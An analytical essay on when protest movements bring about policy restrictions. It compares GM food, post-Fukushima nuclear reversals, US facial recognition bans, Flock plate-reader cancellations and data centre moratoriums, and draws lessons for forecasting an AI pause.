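In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests studied this case to ask whether protest could bring about an American pause on AI development. The researcher concluded that a pause was possible but unlikely soon, mainly because no party in power wanted one. This emphasis on allies in power fits the European evidence well, and forecasters can check for such allies because ministers' names and views are public.

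Some of the other lessons are weaker. The researcher argues from Europe's example that small protests can work. But American protests against GM food were also small and achieved much less, so the European case shows only that a large turnout is not always necessary. The researcher also argues that a trigger event need not be a disaster, because the cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody and still alarmed Europeans. But Americans heard the same news and their regulators carried on.

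The researcher doubts that pressure on AI companies would stop development, because the companies are not chasing short-term profit. That may be right, but European campaigners succeeded by pressing supermarkets rather than the seed company Monsanto, which spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. The AI equivalent of the supermarkets would be businesses that buy AI and could stop using it at little cost. A campaign against them might shrink the market for an AI product without halting research.

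Decentralisation helped European opponents because five governments could hold up approvals for all fifteen member states. The researcher rightly doubts that it would help opponents in the same way in the United States. New York can halt permits for data centres on its own territory, but it has no vote on what Texas allows, and a developer can move to another state.

GM food was also easy to give up. Bernauer cites an estimate that the price of soya would fall by only 1.7% even if every farmer in the world grew the GM kind. People who use AI every day would probably resist losing it more than European shoppers resisted losing GM soya. The researcher replies that a pause on training new models would leave existing ones available, and the European freeze did leave earlier approvals in place. Even so, a halt on new data centre permits resembles the freeze more closely than a pause on AI development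 does, because it stops only new projects and the officials who impose it can already withhold approval.

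## Why did the same nuclear accident reverse policy in some countries only?

Europe and the United States had different scandals over GM crops, so it is hard to separate the effect of the triggers from that of the opposition. Nuclear power allows a cleaner comparison because countries were reacting to the same accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Germany, Switzerland and Italy turned against nuclear power within months, while France, Britain and the United States did not.

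### Six responses

| Country | Movement dates from | Party allies in 2011 | Next major vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1970s | Greens, Social Democrats, Left | State elections, March 2011 | Halt on 15 March, phase-out vote on 30 June 2011 |
| Switzerland | 1970s | Greens, Social Democrats | Parliament, October 2011 | No new reactors, 25 May 2011 |
| Italy | 1970s | Greens, Italy of Values | Referendum, 12–13 June 2011 | Moratorium on 23 March, voters rejected new plants in June |
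| France | 1970s | Greens, some Socialists | President, April 2012 | Safety reviews |
| Britain | 1970s | Greens, Liberal Democrats | General election, May 2015 | Confirmed eight sites for new plants, June 2011 |
| United States | 1970s | Some Democrats | President and Congress, November 2012 | Safety review, licences for two new reactors in February 2012 |

Only Germany closed working reactors. The Swiss government hoped to shut its five by 2034 (Bellona, 2011), so in practice it gave up replacing them. Italy had closed its last reactors after a 1987 referendum, and in 2011 it abandoned a plan to build new ones.

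Italy was already preparing a referendum on nuclear power before the accident. An opposition party had collected the signatures in 2010, and the Constitutional Court had admitted the question in January 2011. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi's government withdrew its nuclear plan to try to cancel the vote, but the vote went ahead and about 94% of voters rejected nuclear power. The result counted only if more than half the electorate voted, and about 55% did. The same ballot asked about water privatisation and a law that shielded Berlusconi from trial, so people who came to vote on those questions probably helped turnout pass the threshold.

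The accident also affected public opinion differently across countries. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) found that support for nuclear power fell in Switzerland, Belgium and Italy but did not change drastically in Britain. A month before the accident, voters in the Swiss canton of Bern had narrowly backed a replacement reactor.

Britain's Liberal Democrats were in government and opposed new reactors, but they had agreed in the 2010 coalition deal not to block them. Having a sympathetic party in government therefore matters less if that party has already conceded the issue. France reacted late. François Hollande, the Socialist who won the 2012 presidential election, promised to cut nuclear power from about 75% of electricity to 50% by 2025, and France later dropped the target. A forecaster who looked only at 2011 would have recorded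 no change in France.

### Thirty-six years of German opposition

In early 1975 a few hundred protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in Baden-Württemberg. The opposition was varied from the start, with local farmers and winegrowers joining students from nearby Freiburg. According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, police cleared the site, several thousand people returned within days, and the occupation lasted most of the year. It ended when the state government, the contractor and the protesters informally agreed on a moratorium, and the plant was never built.

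Wyhl remained a regional issue. The national parties kept nuclear power out of the 1976 election campaign because it divided their own members. Shortly after the election, a company moved its equipment overnight, under police protection, to a reactor site at Brokdorf, in the north. The authorities revealed only afterward that they had licensed the reactor. Two weeks later 10,000 people demonstrated and fought the police, and nuclear power went to the top of the national agenda. State branches of the Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats, both in the federal government, began to adopt antinuclear positions.

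German courts added to the pressure by suspending construction at four sites in 1977. The law required every necessary precaution that science and technology allowed, which let judges examine the safety of each plant. The government also made new licences depend on a workable plan for nuclear waste, and issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. Opponents rarely stopped a plant outright, but the delays were expensive. Kolb cites an estimate that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without court-ordered delays and changes in safety rules.

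The Green party grew out of this movement. Under proportional representation a small party can decide who governs, and Germany's federal system gave the Greens frequent chances to do so in state elections. In 2000, in a national coalition with the Social Democrats, they negotiated a law to close every reactor by 2021, according to RANE's *Nuclear Power in Europe After Fukushima* (2011). Chancellor Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, had to keep the law while she governed with the Social Democrats from 2005. In autumn 2010, now governing with the Free Democrats, she extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, according to *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a student thesis on the phase-out. One estimate put the energy companies' extra profit at around €73 billion.

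### From extension to phase-out in four months

On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake, tens of thousands of people formed a human chain between Stuttgart and the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant. They had planned it before the accident to protest against the extension of reactor lifetimes. The Baden-Württemberg state election was two weeks away. On 15 March Merkel announced a three-month moratorium. BASE, Germany's nuclear waste regulator, records that the seven oldest reactors stopped for that period and that an eighth was already off the grid.

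The Christian Democrats had led Baden-Württemberg since 1953. On 27 March 2011 they won 39.0% of the vote, down 5.2 points, according to DW's *Green victory* (2011). The Greens doubled their share to 24.2% and had enough seats to govern with the Social Democrats, who won 23.1%. Turnout was 66.2%, nearly 13 points higher than in 2006, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state*.

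On 30 May the government agreed to keep the eight reactors shut and close the other nine by 2022. The lower house of parliament approved the plan on 30 June by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions. The Left was the only party to vote against it, because it wanted an earlier date, according to DW's *Phaseout confirmed* (2011). The new end date was one year later than the one the Greens had negotiated in 2000, so Merkel had returned to a policy abandoned less than a year before. A recently repealed law can speed up a reversal in the same way as the stalled proposals in Congress and New York.

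The energy companies sued, and the Swedish firm Vattenfall alone sought €4.7 billion. Germany's constitutional court upheld most of the reversal and allowed compensation only for some losses. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.4 billion, roughly 3% of the profit expected from the extension. A company that wins a favourable policy from a government should probably not expect full compensation if the policy is reversed.

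### Accident, election or movement?

Without Fukushima, Germany would have been very unlikely to reverse its nuclear policy in 2011, because Merkel had just put considerable political effort into extending reactor lifetimes and the next federal election was two years away. But the accident can't explain why Germany acted and France did not.

The Baden-Württemberg election probably explains the speed of Germany's reversal, since Merkel announced the halt twelve days before the vote. OSW's *Elections to regional parliaments* (2011) cites a survey in which 87,000 former Christian Democrat voters and 61,000 former Free Democrat voters moved to the Greens, together about 3% of the five million votes cast. The Greens and Social Democrats finished about three points ahead of Merkel's coalition, which would have led by about three points if these voters had stayed. Some of them would have left anyway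 because of a bitter dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart.

The Baden-Württemberg election explains Germany's moratorium better than it explains the phase-out. If the moratorium had been only a campaign gesture, Merkel could have restarted the reactors in June. Instead, her government made the closures permanent after it had lost the state. The defeat may have persuaded her that the issue would continue to lose her votes, and there were more state elections that year. But an upcoming election did not lead to a phase-out in France, where a presidential vote was thirteen months away.

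How much the movement mattered depends on whether one imagines removing only the 2011 demonstrations or the whole movement since Wyhl. The same researcher who studied the GM case for AI protesters guessed, after a few hours on each case, that protest raised the probability of Germany's phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. That is plausible, perhaps generous, for the 2011 demonstrations alone. Without the whole movement, there would have been no Green party for the government to lose votes to and no earlier phase-out law to restore, and a German government would probably have ordered a safety review, as the British one did. My rough reading of the evidence is that the movement made Germany vulnerable to a policy reversal, while the accident determined the month it happened and the election determined the day.

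A forecaster on 1 January 2011 could have seen that vulnerability and still had little reason to predict a reversal that year. Nuclear power plants had two major accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, in the 32 years from 1979 to 2010, which suggests about a 6% chance a year. Even with a 50% chance that Germany would reverse its policy after the next one, the forecast for 2011 would have been about 3%. By the evening of 12 March, three days before the halt, the same forecaster should have said 50%.

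### Why a strong French movement failed

France had as strong an anti-nuclear movement as Germany. The French movement's first large rally drew about 15,000 people in 1971, and between 40,000 and 60,000 protested at the fast-breeder reactor site at Malville in 1977. That protest ended in violence, and the movement lost its mass following.

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt offered the best-known explanation in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The four countries had similar kinds of activists and similar pro-nuclear alliances, so Kitschelt looked for the difference in their institutions, specifically how easily outsiders could influence policy and how well the state could carry it out.

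| | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at carrying out policy | Sweden | France |
| Weak at carrying out policy | United States | West Germany |

Opponents mostly worked through hearings, parties and elections in open political systems, and turned to occupations and confrontation in closed ones. Where the state was weak at carrying out policy, they could stall a programme without changing the government's position, as German opponents did in the courts. French opponents could neither change the government's position nor stall the programme. Between 1975 and 1981 they sued over more than fourteen planned plants, and the courts dismissed or rejected nearly all the cases.

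Kolb tested this and other explanations on 18 rich democracies, measuring the share of each country's planned reactors that it had cancelled or closed by the time of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. These are the scores for the six countries.

| Country | Movement strength (0–8) | Conflict between and within parties (0–3) | Openness of institutions (0–12) | Programme stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8 | 2 | 8 | 34% |
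| Switzerland | 7 | 2 | 10 | 44% |
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 7 | 25% |
| France | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Britain | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 8 | 40% |

Movement strength would have been almost useless for predicting which countries reversed policy in 2011, since it averages 6.0 in the three that did and 5.7 in the three that did not. Party conflict and openness work much better. A forecaster using those scores, which were 25 years old, would have correctly picked Germany, Switzerland and Italy but wrongly picked the United States. The American score was out of date by 2011, because President Obama and most Republicans supported new reactors.

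Kolb ranked all 18 countries on each factor and measured how closely that ranking matched their ranking by how much of their nuclear programme they stopped, on a scale from −1 to 1. Party conflict scored 0.63, hostile public opinion 0.57 and movement strength 0.34. The score for movement strength is not statistically significant, but chance would produce one that large only about 8% of the time, so movement strength may well matter somewhat. Kolb thinks movements mostly work indirectly, by changing opinion and dividing the parties.

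The strong result for party conflict deserves less weight than it first appears to. A country gets the top score if a major party opposes new reactors or wants to abandon nuclear power, and the scores cover the same years as the cancellations. Where that party was in government, the score partly measures the outcome it is meant to explain. The openness scores are also less reliable than they look, since Kolb gives Germany 8 and Sweden 2, whereas Kitschelt classed Germany as closed and Sweden as open.

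### Austria's 30,000 votes

Austria finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, in 1978 and then asked voters whether to switch it on. On 5 November they voted no by 50.47% to 49.53%, a margin of about 30,000 votes in 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant never opened.

The movement was only moderately strong, at 4 on Kolb's scale, and the public was evenly split. The governing Social Democrats had called the referendum because they expected to win it. Kolb thinks they very probably would have won if most leaders of the conservative People's Party had not publicly argued for a "no", though the party took no official position. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if the government lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote against the plant whatever they thought of it.

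If 15,000 people had voted the other way, Austria would have had a working reactor, and historians would probably have written about why its anti-nuclear movement failed. A forecaster could not have been confident in either result, but could have known in advance that a binding vote would take place on a set date and that a major party's leaders had joined one side.

### Where governments build

The choice of sites matters as well as national politics. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich studied these choices in *Site Fights* (2008), using data on close to 500 Japanese municipalities and case studies from Japan, France and the United States. He found that planners of nuclear plants, dams and airports sought out poorly organised communities that were unlikely to resist. When people protested anyway, the authorities tended to use compulsion, such as land expropriation and policing, and moved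 to payments and persuasion only under sustained pressure.

If planners avoid places where people would resist a project, the places with projects are not a representative sample. Low rates of protest, like the one movement in 20 communities that McAdam and Boudet found, may partly reflect developers' choice of sites. The number of protests can also rise with no change in public opinion, because a building boom uses up the sites where people are unlikely to resist. Aldrich's statistical evidence comes from one country with an unusually powerful bureaucracy, so it is unclear how far it applies to private developers elsewhere.

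Local opposition can also stop a nuclear plant without changing national policy. In Brittany, determined local resistance led President Mitterrand to cancel the planned reactors at Plogoff in 1981, while the national programme shrank only slightly, and for other reasons. Kitschelt lists several features that predict local protest, including secretive decisions, the pattern of rural settlement and whether the area already has polluting industry.

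### Moves back toward nuclear power

Several of the countries that reversed policy have since moved back toward nuclear power. Japan's government backed it again in April 2014, three years after the accident. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, when Greens were in the government. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Belgium decided to keep two reactors running for ten more years, and in May 2025 its parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

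Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, about 4.3 million people voted to restart it if regulators found it safe and 1.5 million voted against, but the referendum failed because it needed about 5 million votes in favour. In the same year, Italy's cabinet approved a draft law to allow new reactors, and the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on them.

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months later than planned, despite the energy crisis. It was the only one of the six countries to shut down working reactors because of Fukushima, and dismantling a reactor is much harder to undo than repealing a law. Reactor construction after Chernobyl suggests a similar fading, since the accident's effect wore off in some groups of countries after ten to thirty years. For a company, whether a government will reverse its policy is therefore a separate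 question from whether the reversal will outlast the company's investment.

### Did long opposition make a reversal more likely?

The six movements were about the same age in 2011, so comparing them can't show much about whether a movement's age matters. The French movement was among the oldest, though, so forty years of opposition did not guarantee a reversal. Short campaigns have also won. One of Denmark's two major electricity utilities announced plans for a first reactor in 1973, and the government shelved nuclear power in 1976 after polls showed strong opposition. Irish opponents began to organise after the 1977 election, and the government postponed its only planned plant in May 1980. Neither country had a working reactor to give up. In Kolb's data, the four countries whose movements had only to prevent the first plant all abandoned their programmes completely.

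Whether an anti-nuclear movement has stayed active may matter more than how old it is. Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, followed 12 democracies for two years after the accident. They hypothesise that an accident leads to intense protest more easily where opponents can draw on existing organisations and an existing debate, and that it then changes policy more easily where the protest matches public opinion and has major political allies. They leave these hypotheses for others to test. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparison of Western European countries, concludes that neither hostile public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

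Germany fits that account well, and the human chain of 12 March is a good example. Long opposition had produced a party, a body of law and an earlier phase-out timetable, all of which were available when the accident happened. French opponents had been active for as long but had achieved much less. Long opposition therefore probably made a reversal more likely only where it had produced something a government could use or had to fear. A forecaster can check for those things directly, and once they are known, the number of years of opposition adds little to the forecast.

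Six countries are too few to settle why only some of them reversed policy. If a trait has nothing to do with nuclear policy and happens to apply to three of the six, the chance that those three are Germany, Switzerland and Italy is 1 in 20. A researcher who tries 14 unrelated traits of this kind has about an even chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. Party allies, open institutions and an approaching vote are all plausible explanations, but they tend to occur together, so their effects can't be separated with only six cases.

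*The Fukushima Explosion and Comparative Nuclear Energy Policy* also has three countries that changed course and three that did not, but with Taiwan in place of Germany and India in place of Britain. Both sets were chosen so that half the countries reversed policy, so neither gives a base rate for how often an accident leads to a reversal. Estimating that rate would require looking at every country that had or planned reactors in March 2011. The comparison can still rule out simple rules, such as "a strong movement plus an accident means a reversal", because France is a clear exception.

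## Why did facial recognition bans spread fast and then stall?

By the end of 2020, roughly 18 American cities had barred their police from using facial recognition, and five more municipalities followed in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. None did so in 2022 or 2023. Some of the restrictions were reversed within a year or two, while reversals of several nuclear phase-outs took a decade or more.

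### From San Francisco to Bellingham

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to stop city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) led the campaign. The ban was part of a wider ordinance that required the board's approval for surveillance technology and let residents sue over violations, according to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by criminal defence lawyers. The ban restricted future use but changed little in practice, because the city's police were not using the software at the time.

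Civil liberties groups objected to tracking people in public, however accurate the software was, while racial justice groups stressed that it was less accurate for some people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Some conservatives also worried about surveillance. At a hearing in May 2019, Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, called for a pause on facial recognition.

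Wrongful arrests showed how facial recognition errors could harm people. MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post that the first known case, the arrest of a Black man in Detroit, reached the press in June 2020. By May 2024, at least seven innocent Americans had sued over such arrests, six of them Black.

The Detroit story appeared a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, setting off nationwide protests against police violence. Within one week in June, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress regulated the technology. Austin's council passed a ban that month along with limits on tear gas and chokeholds. A local campaigner told The Washington Post that reforms people had discussed for years "suddenly became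 possible". This supports the idea that forecasters should look for stalled proposals, which also mattered after the Exxon Valdez spill.

| Place | Date | Vote | Who campaigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 14 May 2019 | 8–1 | ACLU of Northern California |
| Boston | 24 June 2020 | Unanimous | ACLU of Massachusetts, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Minneapolis | 12 February 2021 | Unanimous | Local coalition on police surveillance |
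| King County, Washington | 1 June 2021 | 9–0 | ACLU of Washington |
| Bellingham, Washington | 2 November 2021 | Ballot, won by 10 points | Local activists, with the council opposed |

The Minneapolis coalition had wider aims before Floyd's death and then decided to focus on facial recognition, according to VICE's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?*. A single demand also helped marchers in the Belgian experiment on politicians. *Cities Are Weighing The Dangers And Benefits Of Facial Recognition* (Kaste, 2021) reports that in King County, which includes Seattle, the ban's sponsor stressed that conservatives and liberals had voted together.

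### The retreat of 2022

Virginia's legislature restricted facial recognition in early 2021 with support from both parties. From that July, local police could not use it without the legislature's authorisation. A year later, a new law let them use it under conditions, including that the software score at least 98% accuracy across demographic groups in federal tests. The new law addressed concerns about biased errors but did little to address concerns about surveillance. Restrictions that campaigners win by pointing to a technology's faults are likely to weaken as the technology improves.

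New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and lifted the ban in July 2022. Homicide reports there had risen 67% over two years compared with the two years before, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), which also cites increased lobbying by developers as a cause of the retreat from bans. Vermont loosened its near-total ban to allow searches in child sex crime cases, Reuters reported.

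California barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras until the end of 2022. The rule expired after the state senate failed to make it permanent, as CPO Magazine described. The coalition behind it then split. Assemblyman Phil Ting, who had worked with the ACLU on the moratorium, proposed a bill to allow the technology, while the ACLU backed a rival bill to ban it in body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*.

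Rising crime explains New Orleans well but does not fully explain why new bans stopped. American homicides rose by almost 30% in 2020, mostly from the summer onward, but cities kept passing bans until November 2021. Another plausible cause is that the willing cities had already acted, since many of the early bans came from the areas around San Francisco and Boston. Attention also moved away from policing, as Anthony Downs's cycle would suggest. Most states were never close to a ban. In Campus Safety Magazine's *Campuses, Law Enforcement Reckon with Facial Recognition Bans*, a security industry lobbyist said that 17 states had rejected broad prohibitions over two legislative cycles. That total includes bills that legislators ignored, as they do most bills.

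The company pauses had different outcomes. Amazon extended its one-year halt indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft was waiting for a federal law that Congress did not pass, and in 2024 it barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM agreed in 2023 to build a biometric system for Britain's Home Office that would include face matching. The pauses did little to reduce supply, because police could buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images taken from social media and other websites.

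### How many bans remain

There is no reliable current count of facial recognition bans. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, told The Washington Post in 2024 that 21 cities and Vermont had voted for bans. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* put the number of partial or total local bans at 17 in May 2022. Different definitions of a ban probably account for most of the gap. Without New Orleans, the trade group's list has about 20 cities, a reasonable estimate of how many bans remain in effect.

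Most of the bans bind only the police and other city departments. Portland, Oregon, also restricted private businesses, according to Innovation & Tech Today's *13 Cities Where Police Are Banned From Using Facial Recognition Tech*. A more important difference is whether police may use results from somebody else's software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that unless a ban forbids this, city employees can ask another agency to run the search. Bellingham's measure covers any information derived from the technology, according to EPIC's *Bellingham, WA Bans Government Use of Facial Recognition, Predictive Policing Tech* (2021).

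Austin's ban has a similar clause, but its police got around it. MacMillan found in police emails that Austin officers received results from at least 13 face searches by the police in Leander, a nearby suburb. San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five searches. None produced a match, and the department faced no consequences from the city.

### Europe's exceptions and Britain's expansion

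Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places. It makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow police to use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Police may still search recorded footage under looser conditions. The European Parliament had wanted no exceptions for real-time use, but national governments insisted on them.

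The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did. Enforcement may be difficult. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), Clearview has not complied with earlier European privacy fines, and regulators have little power over a company with no offices or assets in the EU.

The EU ban is narrower than San Francisco's but probably harder to repeal, because changing it requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. Its exceptions may also reduce pressure to loosen it, since Virginia, New Orleans and Vermont all loosened their rules to let police investigate crimes that the original rules had not exempted.

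Britain has expanded police use of live facial recognition instead of banning it. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policies and resumed using it. In August 2025 the government announced ten more camera vans for seven forces, and in January 2026 it said it would increase the total to 50. British campaigners had the same accuracy studies, and Britain had its own protests after Floyd's death. But British local councils don't control what equipment the police use, so opponents had no equivalent of the San Francisco board to persuade.

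### The cancellation of plate-reader contracts

The fight over police surveillance in the United States has since moved to Flock Safety, whose cameras record licence plates and other features of passing vehicles. Police can search data from other places as well as their own. Flock says its cameras run in 6,000 communities (Rankin, 2026, *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*).

The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing over license plate readers, lists 284 local governments that ended contracts for them between January 2025 and 22 October 2026, almost all with Flock. The list leaves out places that only paused or changed supplier. Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, each appear twice, so the true total is slightly lower. Sorting the entries by month gives roughly these counts.

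| Period | Contracts ended | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| June–December 2025 | 21 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 36 | 6 |
| July 2026 | 22 | 22 |
| August 2026 | 86 | 86 |
| September 2026 | 88 | 88 |
| 1–22 October 2026 | 30 | about 42 at that pace |

A forecaster who extended the pace of the first half of 2026 would have expected about six cancellations in August and been wrong by a factor of fourteen. Accounting for the February trigger would not have helped. Amazon's doorbell-camera company Ring cut ties with Flock that month after an unpopular Super Bowl advertisement, and *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) linked several cancellations to the episode. But the database lists seven cancellations for January, five for February and four for March.

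The July rise was a better sign, and it came before ACLED counted a record number of anti-Flock demonstrations in August. The campaign group DeFlock counted 485 events in one August week, but these included talks that ACLED would exclude. In rural North Carolina, about 30 people came to a shepherd's "Popsicles for Privacy" evening, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *‘It seemed like every town in America had something going on’* (2026). Protest probably sped up the cancellations, but they had other causes too, particularly news reports about officers who had used the cameras to stalk people. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 cases of misuse. Michigan Public (2026) reported that many city officials had also discovered that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched their data.

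The 284 cancellations are under 5% of the communities Flock says it serves. The company said in August that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), but Flock did not say how many partnerships it had gained. A forecaster who correctly predicted the backlash could still have been wrong to conclude that the network was shrinking.

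### Is the coalition broader than in 2019?

Opposition to Flock is clearly more bipartisan than support for facial recognition bans was. Those bans came mostly from Democratic cities, and their Republican supporters had little power over the result. On 28 August 2026, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. On 31 August, Florida's transport department, under Republican governor Ron DeSantis, revoked permits for plate readers beside state highways. Florida gave agencies 30 days to remove them, according to The Next Web's *Florida and Texas both moved against Flock cameras in a single week*. Both main candidates for governor of Pennsylvania supported a ban, as Rankin reported. An organiser in Marietta, Georgia, described an audience of democratic socialists, libertarians and conservatives.

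Some police also gave up the cameras themselves. Sheriffs or police made about a third of the September decisions in the Institute for Justice database. The chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said, "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system". Police had mostly resisted facial recognition bans or got around them, but a chief who cancels a contract has much less reason to resist or get around that decision.

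Police organisations still support the technology, though, and some of their anger is at the company. Flock's chief executive said in an interview that people's concerns were with the users, not with Flock. The president of the Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, accused him of portraying officers as the problem. Similar divisions between an industry and its supporters hurt British banks after the financial crisis. But if officials turned against Flock and not against plate readers, they can replace it with another supplier.

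### Will the cancellations last?

Denver ended its contract with Flock and then hired a rival, Axon, for the same service in March 2026 (Breached.company, 2026). Other places refused a replacement. Albany, California, voted down a contract with Motorola three days before its Flock contract expired (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*), and Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon.

Ending a contract is a weaker step than passing a ban, because a council or sheriff can sign a new one. On 16 November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to stop using Flock, five months after a majority had voted to keep it (PANA, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*, 2026), and it could change its mind again. The council in New Bedford, Massachusetts, went further and overrode the mayor's veto 8–3 to enact a ban by ordinance (Focal News, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans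 Flock License Plate Cameras*, 2026). Providence's council passed a ban on 3 December, but its mayor has promised a veto. Florida's order is a one-page memo from an official whose governor is about to leave office, so the next administration could withdraw it quickly.

Unlike the facial recognition bans, each Flock cancellation makes others more likely, because the service is less useful to a police force when fewer of its neighbours have it. Richmond, Virginia, gave this as a reason for not renewing. The effect also works in reverse if enough places return.

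American homicides fell sharply between 2022 and 2025, so the Flock campaign has not faced the pressure that ended the New Orleans ban. About 80% of the cancellations are also less than six months old. Their survival so far is therefore almost no evidence that they will last. The coalition's breadth gives opponents of the cameras some reason for optimism, but Virginia's restriction also had bipartisan support and lasted a year.

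### Forecasting how long a restriction lasts

A restriction's duration matters to a company as much as its probability, though forecasting questions usually cover only the probability. If a city has a 20% chance of banning a product next year, the expected loss is 0.2 years of sales if the ban would last one year and two years of sales if it would last ten.

The facial recognition bans give a rough base rate for repeal. By May 2024, about 21 city bans had been in force for an average of three and a half years, or about 74 years in total. New Orleans is the only clear repeal, which gives a rate of about 1.4% a year. At that rate, about 93% of city bans would last five years. If two more repeals went unnoticed, the rate would be about 4% a year, and about 81% would last five years. The state bans in Virginia and California fared much worse, but they are a poor basis for a rate because they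 became well known when they ended.

Forecasters should check whether a restriction has an expiry date before looking at the coalition behind it. Whether it expires is known on the day it passes, and seems to matter more than the number of groups in support. San Francisco's ban continues unless its opponents win a vote, while California's ended because its supporters failed to win a vote to renew it, long after the 2020 protests. Plate-reader cancellations fall in between, since police who want the cameras back usually need a council to approve the money, but some sheriffs can decide alone.

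Forecasters also need to specify whether a restriction must work to count, or only exist. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found that successes were often partial or reversible. They treat implementation as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. They chose well-documented cases, so their study can't show how often this happens. Austin's face searches are one example. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the cameras stayed up after the city cancelled its Flock contract, and the police chief unplugged them, according to *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026). A good forecasting question about the Flock cancellations would be what share of the 284 places will have working plate readers from any supplier at the end of 2027.

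## Which American counties restricted data centres, and did protest predict it?

Opponents of plate readers had to persuade a council or a sheriff to end a contract, whereas opponents of data centres usually need a local government to change its land-use rules, which thousands of American cities, townships and counties can do. Miklian's study of these decisions is the closest thing to a direct test of whether opposition predicts restrictions, because it covers every county, including the large majority that imposed none. Project announcements were a useful warning sign. The evidence that protest predicts restrictions is much weaker, and some of it suggests that restrictions were less likely where people protested.

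### The projects and the restrictions

Miklian merged four public lists into an inventory of 2,191 data centre projects and placed 2,156 of them in 703 counties. The data on restrictions come from Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026), for which AI research agents collected about 4,400 ordinances, minutes and news articles. In April 2026 its inventory listed 222 moratoriums in 30 states, including some on solar, wind, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining. Miklian used a later version with 685 entries and kept the 603 that named data centres, had a usable date and were no longer pending. These cover 445 counties.

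A county counts as restricting data centres when any local government inside it does. Of the 175 matches between projects and rules that Miklian reviewed, only 39 involved a rule made by a county government, and most of the others involved cities and townships. A six-month pause in one township therefore counts as a restriction for the whole county, even if a developer can build a few miles away.

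The inventory marks 234 of its 603 restrictions for further checking. Its systematic search ran from May to July 2026, so it probably misses many later ones. Other counts differ widely. In August the National League of Cities knew of only 76 local governments that had tried to pause or ban data centres, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). By early November, Ohio alone had 125 local moratoriums, according to Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026).

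### Projects as a warning sign

Most of the counties that adopted a restriction had no data centre project on record.

| Project history when the county first adopted a restriction | Counties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded project | 256 | 57.5% |
| Project on record by then | 147 | 33.0% |
| Order of events unclear | 33 | 7.4% |
| Projects only afterwards | 9 | 2.0% |

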